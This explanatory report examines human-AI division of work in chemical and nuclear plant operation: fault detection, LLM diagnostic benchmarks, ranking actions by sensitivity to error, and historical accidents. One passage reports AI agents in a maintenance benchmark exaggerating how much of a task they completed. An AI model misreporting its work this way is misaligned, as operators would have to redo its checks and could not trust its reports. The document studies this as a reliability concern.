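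In the example plant, an operator who used to scan temperature trends every hour might now spend that time reading the AI's explanations. Technicians might write fuller maintenance notes because the AI reads them. Managers might see that each alarm takes less time to handle and give the operator two more units to watch. The three-minute delay in the alarm example would then become normal, and the one-press approval that worked well in its first month would often come too late.

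Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, similarly observes that moving tasks to AI can create new tasks for people, and warns against leaving people with only marginal work. Parasuraman and colleagues also accept that automation changes what people do, so their disagreement with Dekker and Woods is mostly about whether a method for assigning tasks can still be useful.

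De Winter and Dodou think it can. They object that theories about cooperation between people and machines are hard to test and don't show whether to automate a particular function. The criticism is fair, because somebody has to decide before the AI goes live whether its account can write to the feed controller, and good teamwork doesn't settle that. But Dekker and Woods give a convincing reason to revisit the decision once the operator's job has changed.

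### How nuclear reviewers examine the split

US nuclear regulators use a procedure that includes this kind of revision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) guides the staff who review how a plant's designers have accounted for the people who will run it. Under the 2012 edition, designers start with the plant's safety goals and break them into functions, such as removing heat. For each important function, they record why the plant needs it, when it is needed, and which readings show that it is working.

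Engineers assign each function to people, automatic equipment or both, and document their reasons. They also have to assign backup duties to people, such as monitoring an automatic function, noticing when it fails and taking over. They have to consider the operators' role as a whole, since duties that are manageable separately can be impossible to do together. If later simulator tests or work on tasks and staffing shows that the split doesn't work, the engineers revise it.

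NUREG-0711 does not apply to chemical plants, but the same steps would work for the example reactor. Its designers might have the cooling loop handle normal heat removal, the safety system handle the 105 °C trip, and the operator respond to fouling with advice from the AI. They would have to record that the operator needs three minutes to check the AI's diagnosis. A simulator test in which another unit also needed attention would probably show that the operator cut the feed too late.

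The procedure is good at exposing a missing reason or a forgotten backup duty. It doesn't determine the right level of automation, and two competent teams could justify different answers. According to *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), Roth and colleagues reached a similar view of the field in 2019, concluding that allocation is fundamentally about exploring trade-offs between different ways of splitting the work.

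### Letting the split change during operation

Under dynamic allocation, control of a task moves between the person and the machine as conditions change. Bainbridge described a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse in which a computer took over decisions when a person controlling manually had one other task waiting, or when three tasks were waiting if an autopilot was in control.

The example plant could use a similar arrangement. The AI would only advise while the operator was free, but it could cut the feed if nobody acknowledged the alarm within two minutes. The operator would get practice during quiet shifts and still have help when it was busy.

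People may not use a computer's help as designers expect. Bainbridge quoted an earlier study by Sinaiko in which people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. She also stressed that people must know which tasks the computer is handling. Otherwise, an operator may assume the AI has already cut the feed when it is still waiting for approval.

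The 2025 framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues for power grids, railways and air traffic allows control to shift between people and AI. Besides full human control with AI assistance, it includes joint decision-making, in which the person and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently. Both must keep track of who is doing what, when and how. If the operator cut the feed while the AI started the spare water pump, either action might be right on its own, but together they could overcool the reactor. The reaction would then slow down, and unreacted feed would build up in the vessel and could release its heat later.

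In the framework's most automated mode, the AI runs simple functions by itself and the operator directs them towards a goal. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that no single division of work suits every situation, so each industry has to choose its own. They also want a regulatory officer to assess the final decision against set standards. That could work for a grid plan made hours ahead, but hardly for a feed cut due within five minutes.

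In Leyli-abadi and colleagues' worked example, human operators keep full control. GridOptions, an AI tool in a transmission operator's control room, suggests ways to prevent overloaded power lines up to 24 hours ahead. It shows several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and the operators decide what to do. The researchers would consider giving the tool more authority only after it had proved reliable, robust and explainable.

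The framework also requires that people can take back detailed control if an automated function fails. Bainbridge worried about this handover because the operator would take over during a fault and might be out of practice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that a future version of GridOptions could let operators enter their own plans and compare them with the AI's, which would keep them practising these decisions even when the AI's plan is good enough to use.

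## What can AI find in plant data, and how does it go wrong?

When an AI does the analysis and an operator makes the decisions, the decisions depend on how well the AI interprets the plant's data. Software first cleans the measurements and aligns them in time, then looks for deviations from normal operation. Next it groups related alarms, ranks the possible causes, retrieves the relevant procedure and estimates how long the equipment will last. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) implements much of this chain for a simulated reactor and distillation column, using a statistical monitor to detect faults and LLM agents to plan a response. An error early in the chain can affect every later step.

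Even aligning readings by time can introduce errors. Suppose the example plant's archive records the cooling valve's position every 5 seconds but the vessel's temperature only once a minute. When the temperature rises, the controller opens the valve, and the archive may show the valve moving almost a minute before the temperature changes. An AI that takes earlier events to be causes would wrongly identify the valve's movement as the cause of the temperature rise. Data cleaning can also mislead, because software that fills a gap with a straight line adds readings that were never measured, and a filter that removes brief spikes may delete the only sign of a loose sensor wire.

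### Detecting a deviation

An ordinary alarm compares one measurement with one limit. Principal component analysis (PCA), a long-established method, checks whether many measurements are moving together as they usually do.

An engineer collects data from normal running and rescales each measurement to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. PCA then finds the directions in which the rescaled data vary most. In the example reactor, more feed releases more heat, so the feed rate and the valve opening rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.9, the main direction is "both up or both down", with a variance of 1.9, and the other is "one up, the other down", with a variance of 0.1. The engineer keeps the main direction as the model of normal running.

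For a new rescaled reading $x$, let the columns of $P$ be the directions kept, let $t = P^{\top}x$ be the reading's position along them, and let $\lambda_i$ be the normal variance along direction $i$. PCA monitoring uses two statistics:

$$T^2 = \sum_i \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad \text{SPE} = \lVert x - Pt \rVert^2$$

T-squared measures how far the plant has moved along its usual directions, relative to its normal movement. The squared prediction error (SPE, also called Q) measures how far the reading lies from those directions. If the data follow a normal distribution and the engineer accepts a 1% false alarm rate for each statistic, the limits in this example are 6.6 for T-squared and 0.66 for SPE. The valve opening averages 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

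| What happened | Feed rate | Valve opening | T-squared (limit 6.6) | SPE (limit 0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers raised production | 3 standard deviations high | 3 standard deviations high (55%) | 9.5 | 0 |
| Scale built up in the jacket | Average | 2 standard deviations high (50%) | 1.1 | 2.0 |

T-squared catches unusually large movements in a familiar pattern, which may not be faults, while SPE catches readings that break the pattern. With scale in the jacket, the valve is at 50% while the feed is average. Neither reading is extreme by itself, but the combination is very unusual. An alarm set at three standard deviations on either measurement would not have gone off.

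PCA misses many faults. Researchers often test detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation based on a real chemical plant. *Explainability* (2021) reports average detection rates on it of 61.77% for PCA's T-squared statistic and 74.72% for its SPE statistic, using 15 principal components. One reason for the misses is that basic PCA captures only relations between measurements taken at the same moment. According to *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020), adding earlier readings to the model did not significantly improve the detection of slow-starting faults. Accumulating small deviations over time catches these faults, but only long after they begin.

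### How a feedback loop hides a fault

Scale in the cooling jacket is a slow-starting fault, and the controller compensates by opening the valve further, which hides it. Suppose, for simplicity, that cooling is proportional to the valve opening and the valve starts 40% open. When scale has cut the cooling at any given opening by 20%, the valve is 50% open. When the cut reaches 60%, the valve is fully open, and only then does the temperature start to rise.

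Until that point, the temperature barely correlates with the scale, so an AI that monitors only temperatures would detect no fault. A PCA monitor that includes the feed rate and the valve opening would exceed its SPE limit when the valve was about 46% open and only 13% of the cooling had been lost.

Detecting the fault this way doesn't explain it. Monitoring software commonly splits SPE into a contribution from each measurement. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) uses PCA to detect a fault and identify the top contributing variables, then uses an LLM to explain the fault to operators based on those variables. In the scale example, the feed rate and the valve opening contribute equally to SPE, although the feed rate is exactly average, because SPE measures only the mismatch between them. No sensor measures scale, so it can't appear among the contributing variables. The LLM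 can suggest it only by using knowledge of how a cooling jacket works.

Feedback can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Opening the valve cools the reactor, but the controller opens it when the reactor is hot, so the archive shows large valve openings alongside high temperatures. A model trained only on these records could predict that opening the valve heats the reactor and recommend closing it. Engineers can avoid this by moving the valve deliberately in planned tests or by building the physics into the model.

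The control loop also hides a fault in its own sensor. If the temperature sensor reads 2 °C low, the controller adjusts the cooling until the sensor shows 90 °C, but the vessel is at 92 °C. The reading looks correct, so only comparing it with another measurement can reveal the error.

### Why most alerts are false

Real faults are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Let $\pi$ be the share of time windows that contain a real fault, $d$ the share of those faults that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of normal windows in which it gives a false alarm. The probability that an alert is real is

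$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If one window in 1,000 contains a real fault, and the detector catches 95% of faults and raises false alarms on 1% of normal windows, the share of alerts that are real is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 9%. If each window lasts ten minutes, 1,000 windows take about a week, and the detector gives about eleven alerts in that time, ten of them false.

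An operator who watches 20 such units would get about 220 alerts a week. Checking them at three minutes each would take 11 hours. Because about ten in eleven alerts would be false, the operator would soon learn to distrust them and might start closing them without looking. The operator would then miss almost every real fault the detector had found.

Catching every fault would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Requiring two alerts in a row would remove many false alarms but add ten minutes of delay. That delay is fine for scale that builds up over months, but too long when the reactor is eight minutes from a trip.

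### From alarms to a cause and a forecast

A single fault can set off several alarms. If the cooling-water pump fails, the operator may get alarms for low water flow, a fully open cooling valve, high temperature and high pressure within a few minutes. Software can group these into one event because they occur close together in time and come from connected equipment. This gives the operator less to sort through, but if an unrelated fault starts in the same few minutes, the software may include it in the group and the operator may miss it.

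The earliest alarm in a group isn't always the cause. If the plant has set its low-flow alarm at half the normal flow, a slowly failing pump could overheat the reactor before that alarm sounds. The size of a deviation is also a poor guide to the cause. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) examines a software system in which some signals looked abnormal in 82–98% of the time windows with no fault. The true cause was among the flagged components in 99% of incidents, but it had the largest deviation score in only 8%. The paper proposes telling the model how often each signal looks abnormal when nothing is wrong. This remedy would also apply in a plant, although the plant's signals will behave differently.

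Naming the fault also takes different knowledge from detecting it. *Agentic4PDM* (2026) explains that a detector can learn what normal operation looks like without examples of faults, but identifying a fault requires information that links the deviation to a known type. For the reactor, that could be a maintenance record from the last time the jacket fouled.

Documents can supply some of this knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the plant's documents and adds relevant passages to the LLM's prompt. According to Purdue University, FaultExplainer works this way and uses separate functions for the calculations. The same method can find the procedure for a fouled jacket, but it can also find the wrong one, such as an outdated version or start-up instructions when the reactor is running steadily. The LLM's answer may read just as well when it is based on the wrong procedure.

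The last step is the prognosis, a forecast of how the fault will develop. Suppose scale reduces cooling at a steady rate and has moved the valve from 40% to 50% open in 60 days. A straight-line forecast from those two readings has the valve fully open on day 360. But each equal loss of cooling requires a larger valve movement than the last, so the valve will actually be fully open on day 180.

Sometimes the right answer is that no forecast is possible. In *AssetOpsBench*, a set of test questions about industrial equipment, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ask an AI to predict the energy use of a chiller that had been switched off, with a power reading of 0.0 for days. The AI should reply that it has too little data. An AI that extended the recent readings would forecast zero, which might look reasonable to a reader who didn't know the chiller was off.

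### How accurate are LLMs at diagnosis?

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested seven recent LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process. Each model received a numerical summary of 52 variables and chose from six conditions, including normal running. On average, the models were right 64.67% of the time. Kim then gave them the diagnosis from a much simpler statistical model trained on data from the process. Their accuracy rose to 77.43%, but the simpler model alone scored 83.33%.

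The LLMs were right in some cases where the specialist was wrong, so a perfect choice between their answers would have beaten the specialist, with 92.76% accuracy. But when the specialist was right and the LLM had first been wrong, the LLM's final answer was still wrong in 140 of 295 cases. It switched from a correct answer to a wrong one much less often, in 15 of 99 cases. Telling the models to weigh both sources and not defer automatically to either cut these switches to 6, but raised the missed corrections to 161.

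The models also differed in how they treated the specialist's advice. When Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong at first and the specialist was right, it accepted the correction 97% of the time, but when it was right at first and the specialist was wrong, it kept its answer only 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted the correction in the first case and always kept its answer in the second.

Kim chose a specialist that made enough errors to study, so the possible gain may be smaller with a different one. The results still give a plant good reason to compare any LLM with the diagnostic tool it already has, and to show operators that tool's answer separately. (On the same simulated plant, Alhazmi's model, which could also run simulations, identified the cause in all 15 safety-critical episodes.)

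Benchmarks for equipment maintenance test a longer chain of work. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 99 expert-written tasks, such as classifying a bearing fault or estimating an engine's remaining life, and access to 39 software tools built on published methods. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6%. Both models are older than those Kim tested.

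Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the specialised tools and completed only 25% of the tasks without them. With them, most failures came from calling the right tools in the wrong order. The scores may somewhat overstate how well AI would do in a real plant, because the experts revised or rejected any task that the tools couldn't solve, and a real plant will have some faults that none of its tools can diagnose.

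AssetOpsBench uses data from a data centre's chillers and air-handling units, including 2.3 million sensor readings and 11 years of work orders. Its 141 original tasks involve finding the right data, linking sensors to failures and planning maintenance. The best model in the main test, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of them. Letting agents ask for clarification raised Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate from 59% to 66%. These results are from 2025, and the models are now old. Results also varied widely with the equipment. The completion rate was only 26.7% on a set of compressor faults, but nearly perfect on a set drawn from a system already in use.

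The benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents, correlating several data sources or tracing how equipment is connected. Plants want AI to do this kind of work. *FailureSensorIQ* (2025) tests a narrower part of this work with 8,296 multiple-choice questions about which sensors reveal which failures in ten types of equipment. When a question had several correct answers, models picked exactly the right set less than 21% of the time.

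These scores don't show how often a model would be wrong in a working plant, because the tests use simulations or past data and have a different mix of faults from what an operator sees. In Kim's test, five of every six runs contained a fault, whereas a real plant runs normally most of the time. If an equally skilled model were used there, a much larger share of the faults it reported would be false alarms.

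### What happens when the data or the plant changes

A model can also lose accuracy after it passes its tests, for example because a sensor is faulty. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), Brandt, Puetz and colleagues studied models that estimate a quantity, such as a chemical concentration that nobody measures directly, from other measurements. They corrupted one sensor at a time in nine datasets, making it drift, stick at one value or fail in eight other ways. Every model did worse in at least one case than a method that always predicted the average.

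The most accurate model on clean data was the least robust, and its average error roughly doubled when a sensor failed. Sensor failures did much less harm on the Tennessee Eastman chemical process than on most of the other datasets. Six of the nine models had an average error there within about 1% of their error on clean data. Even so, certain faults on certain sensors made each of the nine models less accurate than predicting the average.

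Detecting the bad sensor first helps a lot. Brandt and colleagues trained one model with random sensors missing. When they then replaced each faulty reading with that sensor's usual average, the model's error rose by only about 3%. In the example plant, checking the sensors before diagnosing the fault could therefore help more than a better diagnostic model.

Changes in equipment or operating conditions can reduce performance more. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, agents completed 84.1% of tasks on familiar equipment but only 42.7% when they moved from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors without new examples. Switching the example reactor to a different product would be a smaller change, but it would still shift the normal relation between feed and cooling, and the PCA monitor could flag every hour of the new product as a fault.

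Slower change causes model drift, in which the plant stops matching the data the model learned from. Pumps wear, technicians replace valves and suppliers change the feed. An engineer can retrain the model every month, but retraining can teach it that a fault is normal. If scale moves the valve from 40% to 41% one month and to 42% the next, each new model learns from data on a slightly more fouled jacket and may never raise an alert. The benchmarks above test models at one point in time, so they don't measure this. A sensible precaution is to keep a model trained when the jacket was clean and compare new models with it.

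LLMs can also invent facts, though this was rare in one recent test. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) tested four models on a simulated copy of computing equipment. The models invented at most 2.1% of the component names and other identifiers they mentioned. The weaker models had much more trouble combining scattered clues. When no single component held the decisive clue, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a fully correct diagnosis in 90% of runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%.

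Agents also exaggerate how much of a task they have completed. Patel and colleagues' automated analysis found 122 cases of this across about 881 runs in AssetOpsBench. Such claims can be harder to catch than an invented pump number, which an operator could spot by looking at the plant drawing. If the AI falsely says it has checked the second temperature sensor, the operator would have to repeat the check to find out.

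### How a wrong analysis reaches the process

An AI that cannot move a valve can still affect the plant through the operator. In the earlier cooling alarm, the operator has five minutes to cut the feed. Suppose the AI ranks a drifting sensor first and the actual cause, a fouled jacket, second. Because of that order, the operator spends three minutes ruling out the sensor and another three confirming the fouling, then cuts the feed a minute too late to prevent a trip.

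The operator may not think of fouling if the AI leaves it off the list. If the AI raises no alert while the valve slowly opens, the plant loses months in which it could have scheduled a cleaning.

Alhazmi recorded a simulated upset in which the diagnosis apparently decided the outcome. A model running with less reasoning attributed the upset to a sticking valve, when the real cause was a change in feed composition, and kept correcting setpoints until the plant tripped. The same model with more reasoning identified the real cause, responded differently and kept the plant running. This was a single pair of runs with the AI acting by itself, but an operator who believed the first diagnosis could easily have made the same corrections.

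Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADMITBench* that a model may correctly identify a loss of cooling and still recommend an action that relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. They therefore judge the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. Under their scheme, an AI that can't tell a fouled jacket from a bad sensor can still give good advice by telling the operator which reading to check first.

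## Which actions are most sensitive to error?

The harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on the action that follows. Suppose an AI mistakes a fouled cooling jacket for a drifting temperature sensor. It could ask a technician to check the sensor, which would take a few minutes and might lead to a trip. It could also advise the operator to silence the 95 °C alarm, or to bypass the 105 °C trip until someone replaces the sensor. Of these actions, only the bypass would leave the relief valve as the reactor's last remaining protection.

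### What makes an action sensitive?

Five properties of an action determine how much an error in it matters. Severity is the size of the loss, from a spoiled batch to several deaths. Reversibility is whether undoing the action also undoes its effects. An operator can restore a feed setpoint in seconds but cannot recover gas that has escaped from a vessel. Time before harm is how long anyone has to intervene, and visibility is whether anyone would know they needed to. A wrong feed rate soon changes the temperature, but a bypassed trip changes no process reading. Reach is whether the action removes a protection or affects many units at once, as a faulty update to every controller on the site would.

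A simple formula estimates the expected harm from one action:

$$H = p \times q \times L$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $q$ is the chance that nothing stops the error in time, and $L$ is the loss if nothing stops it. Severity and reach mostly determine $L$. Reversibility, time, visibility and any protection still in service determine $q$. The product $qL$ is the expected loss if the action is wrong, so it measures the action's sensitivity to error.

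The table compares two actions in the example plant. All the numbers are invented.

| | Changing the feed setpoint | Bypassing the 105 °C trip |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong, $p$ | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that nothing stops the error in time, $q$ | 20% | 1 in 240 |
| Loss, $L$ | $50,000 of spoiled product | $24 million for a wrecked reactor |
| Sensitivity, $qL$ | $10,000 | $100,000 |
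| Expected harm per action, $H$ | $500 | $1,000 |

The figure of 1 in 240 assumes that half of all wrong bypasses stay in place for a month before anyone notices. The reactor reaches 105 °C once in ten years, so it has a 1 in 120 chance of doing so during that month.

In this example, the bypass is less likely to be wrong than the feed change, and an error in it is much less likely to cause a loss, but it is still ten times as sensitive to error. If an AI were wrong one percentage point more often than the plant expected, each feed change would cost another $100 on average and each bypass another $1,000.

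Total harm also depends on how often the plant takes each action. With 200 feed changes and two bypasses a year, errors in feed changes cost an average of $100,000 a year and errors in bypasses $2,000. The plant could save more money by improving its setpoints than by guarding its bypasses. But these averages count a death only as a financial loss, and a company may reasonably accept some spoiled product while refusing any avoidable chance of killing someone.

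Errors can also combine. If an AI's poor feed setpoints brought the reactor to 105 °C five times as often, as in the earlier example, a wrong bypass would also be five times as dangerous.

### A ranking of plant actions

Applying the five properties to the main kinds of plant action gives roughly this order, from most to least sensitive.

| Rank | Action | In the example plant | Reason for the rank |
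|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bypassing a safety function or resetting a trip | Overriding the 105 °C trip | Removes the last automatic protection, and the error stays invisible until the plant needs it |
| 2 | Changing trip limits, control logic or firmware | Raising the trip limit to 110 °C | Can last for years and affect many units, but usually leaves some protection and allows time for review |
| 3 | Start-up, shutdown and changes of mode | Restarting the reactor after cleaning the jacket | Takes many steps in a fixed order, while the plant is outside its normal range |
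| 4 | Opening, isolating or switching equipment | Draining the vessel | Takes effect at once and may release material that nobody can recover |
| 5 | Suppressing alarms | Silencing the 95 °C alarm | Leaves the process alone but hides the next fault; the trip still works |
| 6 | Changing setpoints | Cutting the feed by a fifth | Shows on the screen and is usually easy to reverse, with alarms and trips still in place |
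| 7 | Tuning loops | Halving the gain of the cooling loop | Usually shows up as slow or swinging control before it does harm |
| 8 | Scheduling maintenance | Descaling the jacket in three months instead of one | Leaves weeks in which someone can notice and change the plan |

This order is an engineering judgement, and an unusual action can belong higher than the rest of its class. Moving the reactor's temperature setpoint to 104 °C is more dangerous than isolating a spare pump because it leaves one degree before the trip. Postponing maintenance is normally the least risky decision in the table, but postponing the repair of a trip's broken sensor amounts to bypassing the trip.

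A mistaken feed cut after the 95 °C alarm only wastes some product. If the jacket has fouled and the reactor trips, someone will want to reset the trip and restart. If the jacket is still fouled, the reactor would overheat again, possibly with unreacted feed left in the vessel. The plant is in a safe state while it stays tripped, so a careful check before the restart only delays production.

The same is true of most actions near the top of the table. Plants rarely need to reset a trip, rewrite control logic or start a unit within five minutes. Waiting for human approval is therefore usually least disruptive for the actions where an error would do the most harm.

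Alhazmi similarly restricted an AI supervising a simulated plant. The AI could change setpoints within tested limits, switch on protective functions that engineers had already designed, run procedures that people had audited, do nothing, or begin an orderly shutdown. It had no way to command a valve directly. Shutdown ranks third in the table, but without that option the AI could not stop a process it was unable to save.

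### When doing nothing is the error

A ranking of actions leaves out the mistake of not acting. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers both. Analysts use four categories to identify when taking each control action, or failing to take it, would be unsafe. The table applies these categories to starting a spare cooling-water pump.

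| Unsafe control action | In the example plant |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The main pump fails, nobody starts the spare, and the reactor overheats |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The spare starts while the reactor is already cool, so the reaction slows and unreacted feed builds up |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The spare starts too late to prevent the trip, or before anyone has opened its outlet valve |
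| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The operator stops the spare when the alarm clears, and the reactor heats up again |

Requiring human approval makes it less likely that an action will be taken when it shouldn't be, but more likely that a needed action will be late or missed. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the action. An unnecessary delay is nearly always harmless when the action is bypassing a trip, but it may cause harm when the action is starting a pump.

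An AI can also err by omission. In the upset that Alhazmi's model attributed to a sticking valve, every action the model took had passed the system's checks, but it never switched on the function that would have corrected the feed composition. The plant tripped because of this omission, which the system could not detect by checking each proposal separately.

Misra and colleagues try to allow for both kinds of mistake when they judge an AI's advice. They accept "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as proper recommendations when the evidence is poor or the AI lacks authority. They also check whether a delay would itself be unsafe. The plant's profile sets how far ahead they must check, so an AI can't make waiting look safe by considering only the next minute.

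### How often do people make these errors?

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate the chance of a human mistake. SPAR-H, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, starts from an error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. Analysts multiply these rates by factors that reflect the conditions. For diagnosis, barely adequate time multiplies the rate by 10, high stress by 2 and misleading instruments by 50.

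Suppose another unit takes half of the operator's five minutes in the earlier cooling example. Entering the new setpoint takes another half minute, leaving two minutes for the diagnosis, which would count as barely adequate under SPAR-H. The chance of error rises from 1% to 10%, and high stress doubles it to 20%. Even if the operator is calm and has enough time, a misleading instrument can raise it from 1% to 50%.

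THERP, an older method that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, estimates the chance of a failed diagnosis from the time available. On its standard curve, a control-room crew has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to diagnose an abnormal event within 10 minutes, 1 in 100 within 20 minutes and 1 in 1,000 within 30 minutes.

These figures rely heavily on expert judgement and describe nuclear control rooms, so they can only suggest the scale of the problem in a chemical plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, object that the methods behind such figures need several steps and expert assessment, and don't give objective data about the situation at hand. They searched the records a control system already keeps for better predictors, such as how quickly operators acknowledge alarms and switch to manual control.

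The 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, a fault in the cooling-water system set off a flood of alarms. The volunteers could not repair the fault from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor running without overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the field was assumed to have fixed it. A good response was a series of temporary adjustments, which a simple count of right and wrong actions would describe poorly.

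Comparing SPAR-H's 1 in 100 with LLM benchmark scores would also be misleading. Kim's models chose among six conditions from a table of numbers, whereas the SPAR-H figure is for a trained person diagnosing a problem in a familiar plant. A fair comparison would give the models and the operators the same faults, instruments and time limit of a few minutes.

### Texas City: a start-up with a false reading

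On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a unit after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre distillation tower for more than three hours without removing any. The tower overflowed, and relief valves sent the liquid to a stack that was open to the air. Vapour from the liquid exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

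The control-room operator had closed the tower's outlet valve after a confused exchange about which storage tanks were full. The written procedure required the valve to hold the level at 50% of the instrument's range. Operators usually filled the tower above that level because a loss of flow from it would have triggered the furnace's protective shutdown and ended the start-up.

The level instrument could measure only the bottom 2.7 metres of the tower. Its reading fell from 97% to 78% while the real level climbed to 48 metres. A separate high-level alarm never sounded, and the glass gauge that would have shown the level directly was too dirty to read.

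Start-up and closing a valve both rank fairly high in the table, so the accident partly supports the ranking. But scheduling maintenance ranks last, and here it left the operators without a working measurement of the level, the quantity they most needed to know. Supervisors had known that the level instrument was faulty, but they postponed the repair until after the start-up because the maintenance schedule left too little time.

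In STPA's terms, the main error was a failure to act. By the time the operator opened the outlet, the delay had made this correct action temporarily harmful. Hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The liquid in the tower expanded and overflowed about 15 minutes after the outflow began.

The process-safety evidence suggests that start-up is rightly ranked high. In 1996 Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, analysed 15 years of operation and found that incidents were ten times as likely during start-up as during normal running. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, had put the ratio at five in 1995. Both figures are old, and neither covers shutdown, although BP's guidelines listed shutdown with start-up among the most critical periods.

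One likely reason start-ups are sensitive to error is that they involve more manual work. BP estimated that the Texas City operator needed about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift to run three assigned units when all of them were steady. On the day of the accident, the operator was also managing a start-up. Earlier reviews had recommended a second operator, and the only supervisor with experience of the unit being started had left that morning for a family emergency.

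In December 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, also overfilled during start-up. A newly installed level instrument had failed, and the outlet valve was closed.

### Three Mile Island: people override a correct response

Texas City had no automatic system to stop the tower from overfilling. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the automatic system worked, but the operators turned it down. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open.

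Cooling water escaped through an open valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979). The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, fill completely, and its level was rising even though the system as a whole was losing water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the reactor core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps at full flow.

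Turning down a safety system belongs at the top of the ranking, and this accident supports placing it there. The action did harm because the instruments the operators trusted made it look correct, so they couldn't see their error. The harm didn't come from the action being irreversible or fast, since they could easily have turned the pumps up again and the leak lasted for over two hours.

Operators at Davis-Besse, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, had made much the same mistake 18 months earlier. That reactor was running at only 9% of its power, and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious happened. A ranking of actions should therefore account for the state of the plant. More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that the same error could cause a very serious accident at another plant and urged the company to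 send operators clear instructions, but it did not send any.

The commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. It blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on earlier lessons. A director at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the commission that the prevailing belief had been that "the operator was a force for good". On that belief, analysts who left operators out of a safety analysis were being cautious, because operators could only help.

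### Milford Haven: too many alarms

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Alarms obscured the fault even more at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reported in 1997 that the operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, about one every two and a half seconds.

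The tower there had the same basic fault as the one at Texas City. Liquid flowed in for several hours while the outlet was shut, and the instruments gave false readings for the valve, the level and the outflow. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes the accident as a plant upset but also lists it among start-up accidents, so the accident is uncertain evidence about the risks of start-up.

The Milford Haven accident shows a weakness in the ranking of alarm suppression. Silencing an alarm can hide a fault, but at Milford Haven the operators missed a fault because there were too many alarms. If engineers had reviewed the alarms beforehand and removed the unimportant ones, the operators would have had a better chance of finding the closed valve. Suppression is most dangerous when a person or an AI does it during an upset, without time to check what each alarm means.

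The Health and Safety Executive also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A shutdown carries its own risks, which must be weighed against those of continuing. The agency recommended that control screens give an overview of the process, including a comparison of inflow and outflow, and that an automatic device stop the feed before a tower overfills. Eight years later, the tower at Texas City had no automatic shut-off, and its operator had to read the inflow and outflow on separate screens.

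### Do the accidents support human control?

These accidents are strong evidence that giving a person the final say does not make a process safe. At Three Mile Island, operators wrongly overrode emergency cooling that had responded correctly. Texas City relied on people to prevent overfilling and had no automatic backup. The Chemical Safety Board reproduces an industry ranking that puts operating procedures last among safeguards, because people may have to carry them out while tired, stressed or busy with something else. Emergency shutdown systems rank higher, and measures that need nobody to act, such as storing less hazardous material, rank highest.

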